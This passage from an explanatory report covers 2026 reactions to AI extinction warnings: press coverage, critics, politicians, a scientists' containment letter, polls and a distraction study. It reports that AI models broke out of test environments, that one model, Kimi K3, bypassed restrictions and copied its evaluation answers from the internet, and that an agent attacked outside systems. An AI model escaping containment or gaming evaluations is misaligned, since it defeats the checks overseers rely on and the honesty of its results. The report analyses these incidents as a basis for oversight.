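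The Associated Press account softened Coxon's claim. Coxon wrote that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huamani reported that "some" of them believe it could "threaten human life", a phrase that could describe almost any dangerous technology.

The CNN text makes a similar change to an open letter that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed in July. The signatories asked the American government to support the development of tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but the CNN text describes this as a request to regulate the technology and slow AI down. Someone could sign the letter because she wants governments to be able to slow AI later, without wanting them to do so now.

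Some of these errors make the forecast look more alarming and others make it look less alarming, so a reader can't correct for them by discounting every headline.

### Suspicion, anger and requests for proof

Some people were suspicious of the warnings because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the listings. But she also said she was shocked and pleaded with investors not to buy into a company with such values. If investors took her advice, the warning would hurt the share sale. Kommersant, citing *Politico*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, afterwards ruled out a listing in 2026 because of safety questions. That also counts against the suspicion, although companies delay listings for many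 reasons.

Other critics found the posts too vague. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and thought that fear without examples would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle, since he had revealed nothing about either company that outsiders didn't know. Coxon's remark that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety largely confirms this. Forlini complained that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do, but she was only partly right, because his thread mentioned coordination and a temporary ban.

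The angriest expert response came from Cal Newport, a computer scientist who doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wrote that representatives of an American company were claiming to build what they believe is a weapon of mass destruction. He added that they believe they probably can't prevent it from going off by accident, and that they have no interest in stopping.

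Hubinger and Marks didn't write everything Newport attributed to them. "More than 10%" doesn't mean "probably", Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", and neither man said he wouldn't stop. "Threatened" is also the wrong word for people describing an accident they fear. But Newport's moral complaint doesn't depend on these details. Someone who thinks his employer's work has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone owes the rest of us a good reason for continuing. Every company in the race could give the reason Coxon attributed to Anthropic, that others would do the work less responsibly.

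Newport also tried to identify what the staff were afraid of. He describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. He thinks Hubinger was "likely referring" to the type that attacked outside systems over the summer, which has hacking tools, few checks on its actions and days to work without supervision. Newport wants companies to stop developing these agents and thinks they would lose almost nothing by doing so. He cites OpenAI's review of tens of millions of records from ordinary coding agents, which found no high-severity incidents.

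Newport's guess is wrong, because Hubinger had named recursive self-improvement as his fear in the follow-up post. Newport's remedy might still help, because an AI that does research by itself would have to be an agent that works for long periods without supervision. But giving up such agents would cost the companies much more than he suggests, since they are among the main products the companies hope to sell.

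### What politicians did

Lichtenberg reports that politicians from different parties reacted within about 48 hours. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, according to Blaze Media's article *Poll* (2026). Donald Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the AI race. Axios reported that by 14 September he had dismissed AI guardrails in general, writing that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. His reason for rejecting a ban doesn't address whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that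 the country that wins the race dies with the others.

Some of the legislation came before Coxon's resignation. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, members of both parties had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would authorize Congress to switch off models that threaten the public. But quick action was unlikely because, as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* points out, the House was in recess until November.

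In September, six American technology companies signed an accord with the White House that committed them to safety measures but included no means of enforcement. Kommersant notes that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to slow down together, American authorities might treat the agreement as illegal collusion. A government could remove this risk by exempting such agreements or by setting a limit itself, which is one reason people who want a slowdown ask for more than promises.

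### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The letter's website later listed 420 signatures, and the count had reached 499 by 19 October, according to the Greek site InfoCom.

David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said the direct reason for the letter was that AI models had broken out of test environments, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), a Russian news report. By then the problem went beyond OpenAI and Anthropic, since Meta had confirmed a similar break-in in August. InfoCom adds that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, bypassed its test environment's restrictions and copied the answers to its evaluation from the internet.

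The scientists make three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should contain them securely at once, and at first keep them disconnected from the internet.
- Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise good practice for models that need more access, and to keep track of containment failures.
- Organisations must report such failures to this body, which should eventually make them public.

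The scientists don't mention extinction, superintelligence or any probability. They write that one can see the incidents as evidence that alignment matters, or as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", and they want work on both alignment and cybersecurity. Yann LeCun, who did not sign, has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not an existential risk. His view is close to the scientists' second reading.

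Press reports described a broader demand than the letter made. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters story, says the researchers wanted independent oversight of the most advanced models and argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Signatories may have told reporters this, but neither point is in the letter, which limits the strictest measures to models that can carry out cyberattacks. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said the EU's AI Act was sufficient. The Russian report also presents her remark as a reaction to the letter, but she made it on the Friday before the letter was published.

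These signatures are therefore not evidence of support for any forecast of extinction, though some people treated signatures on the one-sentence statement of 2023 that way. A statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 is a better measure of concern about extinction. Its signatories named extinction among the dangers and asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports more than 1,000 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

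### What the polls measured

In the weeks after Coxon's resignation, several pollsters asked Americans about AI. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Reuters and Ipsos finished a poll of 1,277 people on 20 September, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026, and its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) comes from its regular poll with The Economist. Only the first three rows of the table below are about the end of humanity.

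| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | Concern about a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| YouGov | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |
| Economist/YouGov | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
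| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether AI companies do enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they don't |

Kommersant adds up Politico's three answers and reports that 63% see a real risk. The sum is right, but it combines people who are nearly sure that AI will destroy humanity with people who may have chosen "moderate" while thinking the chance was 2%. Quinnipiac's 73% is even harder to compare with a forecast, because people can be concerned about something they think very unlikely.

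Politico's figure, the 17% of American adults who chose "almost certainly", is the closest of these to a forecast. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, about 5% gave a probability above 70%. The public seems to hold the extreme view more often than researchers do, but choosing an answer from a list takes less thought than writing down a number. The public's answers also depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question, as the Forecasting Research Institute found with odds and percentages, so one poll question isn't enough to establish what people expect.

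The polls differ on how partisan the subject is. Blaze Media stresses the similarity between the two sides, as 17% of both Trump's 2024 voters and those who voted for the Democrats chose "almost certainly". Combining all three answers gives 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Democratic voters. YouGov found a wider gap, which has opened since 2023, when 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. Liberals have since become much more worried, while conservatives have hardly changed.

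None of this shows that Coxon changed many minds. The share of Americans who think AI has a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. If the August poll was about the same size, the three-point rise could easily be due to chance. Liberals' concern could have risen at any time in the three years between YouGov's two polls.

Support for action on AI is broad but depends on the proposal. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults, found that very few want to stop AI completely and that most think the United States must develop it faster than China does. Yet 73% told Reuters/Ipsos that safe development matters more than staying ahead of other countries.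 Many people apparently want both safe development and a lead over other countries, but had to choose between them in the Reuters/Ipsos question.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics often say that extinction forecasts draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested what they call the distraction hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the experiments between February and June 2024, the first and third in the United States and the second in both the United States and Britain.

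Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, one read about its immediate harms, one read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

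The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third). If the headlines also distracted people, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Mostly they didn't:

- **Capability.** Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 in the first experiment. The third experiment gave a smaller rise, which could be chance once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing.
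- **Likelihood.** Neither the second nor the third experiment showed a reliable change.
- **Impact.** In the second experiment, ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, just short of the usual threshold for significance after the same allowance. In the third, which was larger, they did not fall.

The drop of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics, and the larger experiment didn't reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi end their account of the results by saying they found no consistent evidence of distraction. That wording is more cautious than their title and describes what they measured more accurately.

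Every group in the experiments rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and polls in 2026 showed the same ordering in people's worries. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity, and CBS News found a similar difference. But participants in the experiments rated the impact of existential outcomes, if they happened, about as high as the impact of immediate harms. It is hard to believe that they think the end of humanity would be no worse than biased software. The scale may have left too little room at the top, or they may not have taken the existential statements literally. Either way, their answers are a poor guide to how much people would mind extinction.

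The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about discrimination or false information a few minutes later. They can't show the effect of weeks of coverage like that of September 2026. They also don't test the critics' argument about institutions, that legislators and research funders have limited time and money and may spend them on extinction. A person can easily worry about two dangers, but a parliamentary committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on facial recognition. Testing this argument would require counting bills, hearings and grants on both subjects before and after the warnings.
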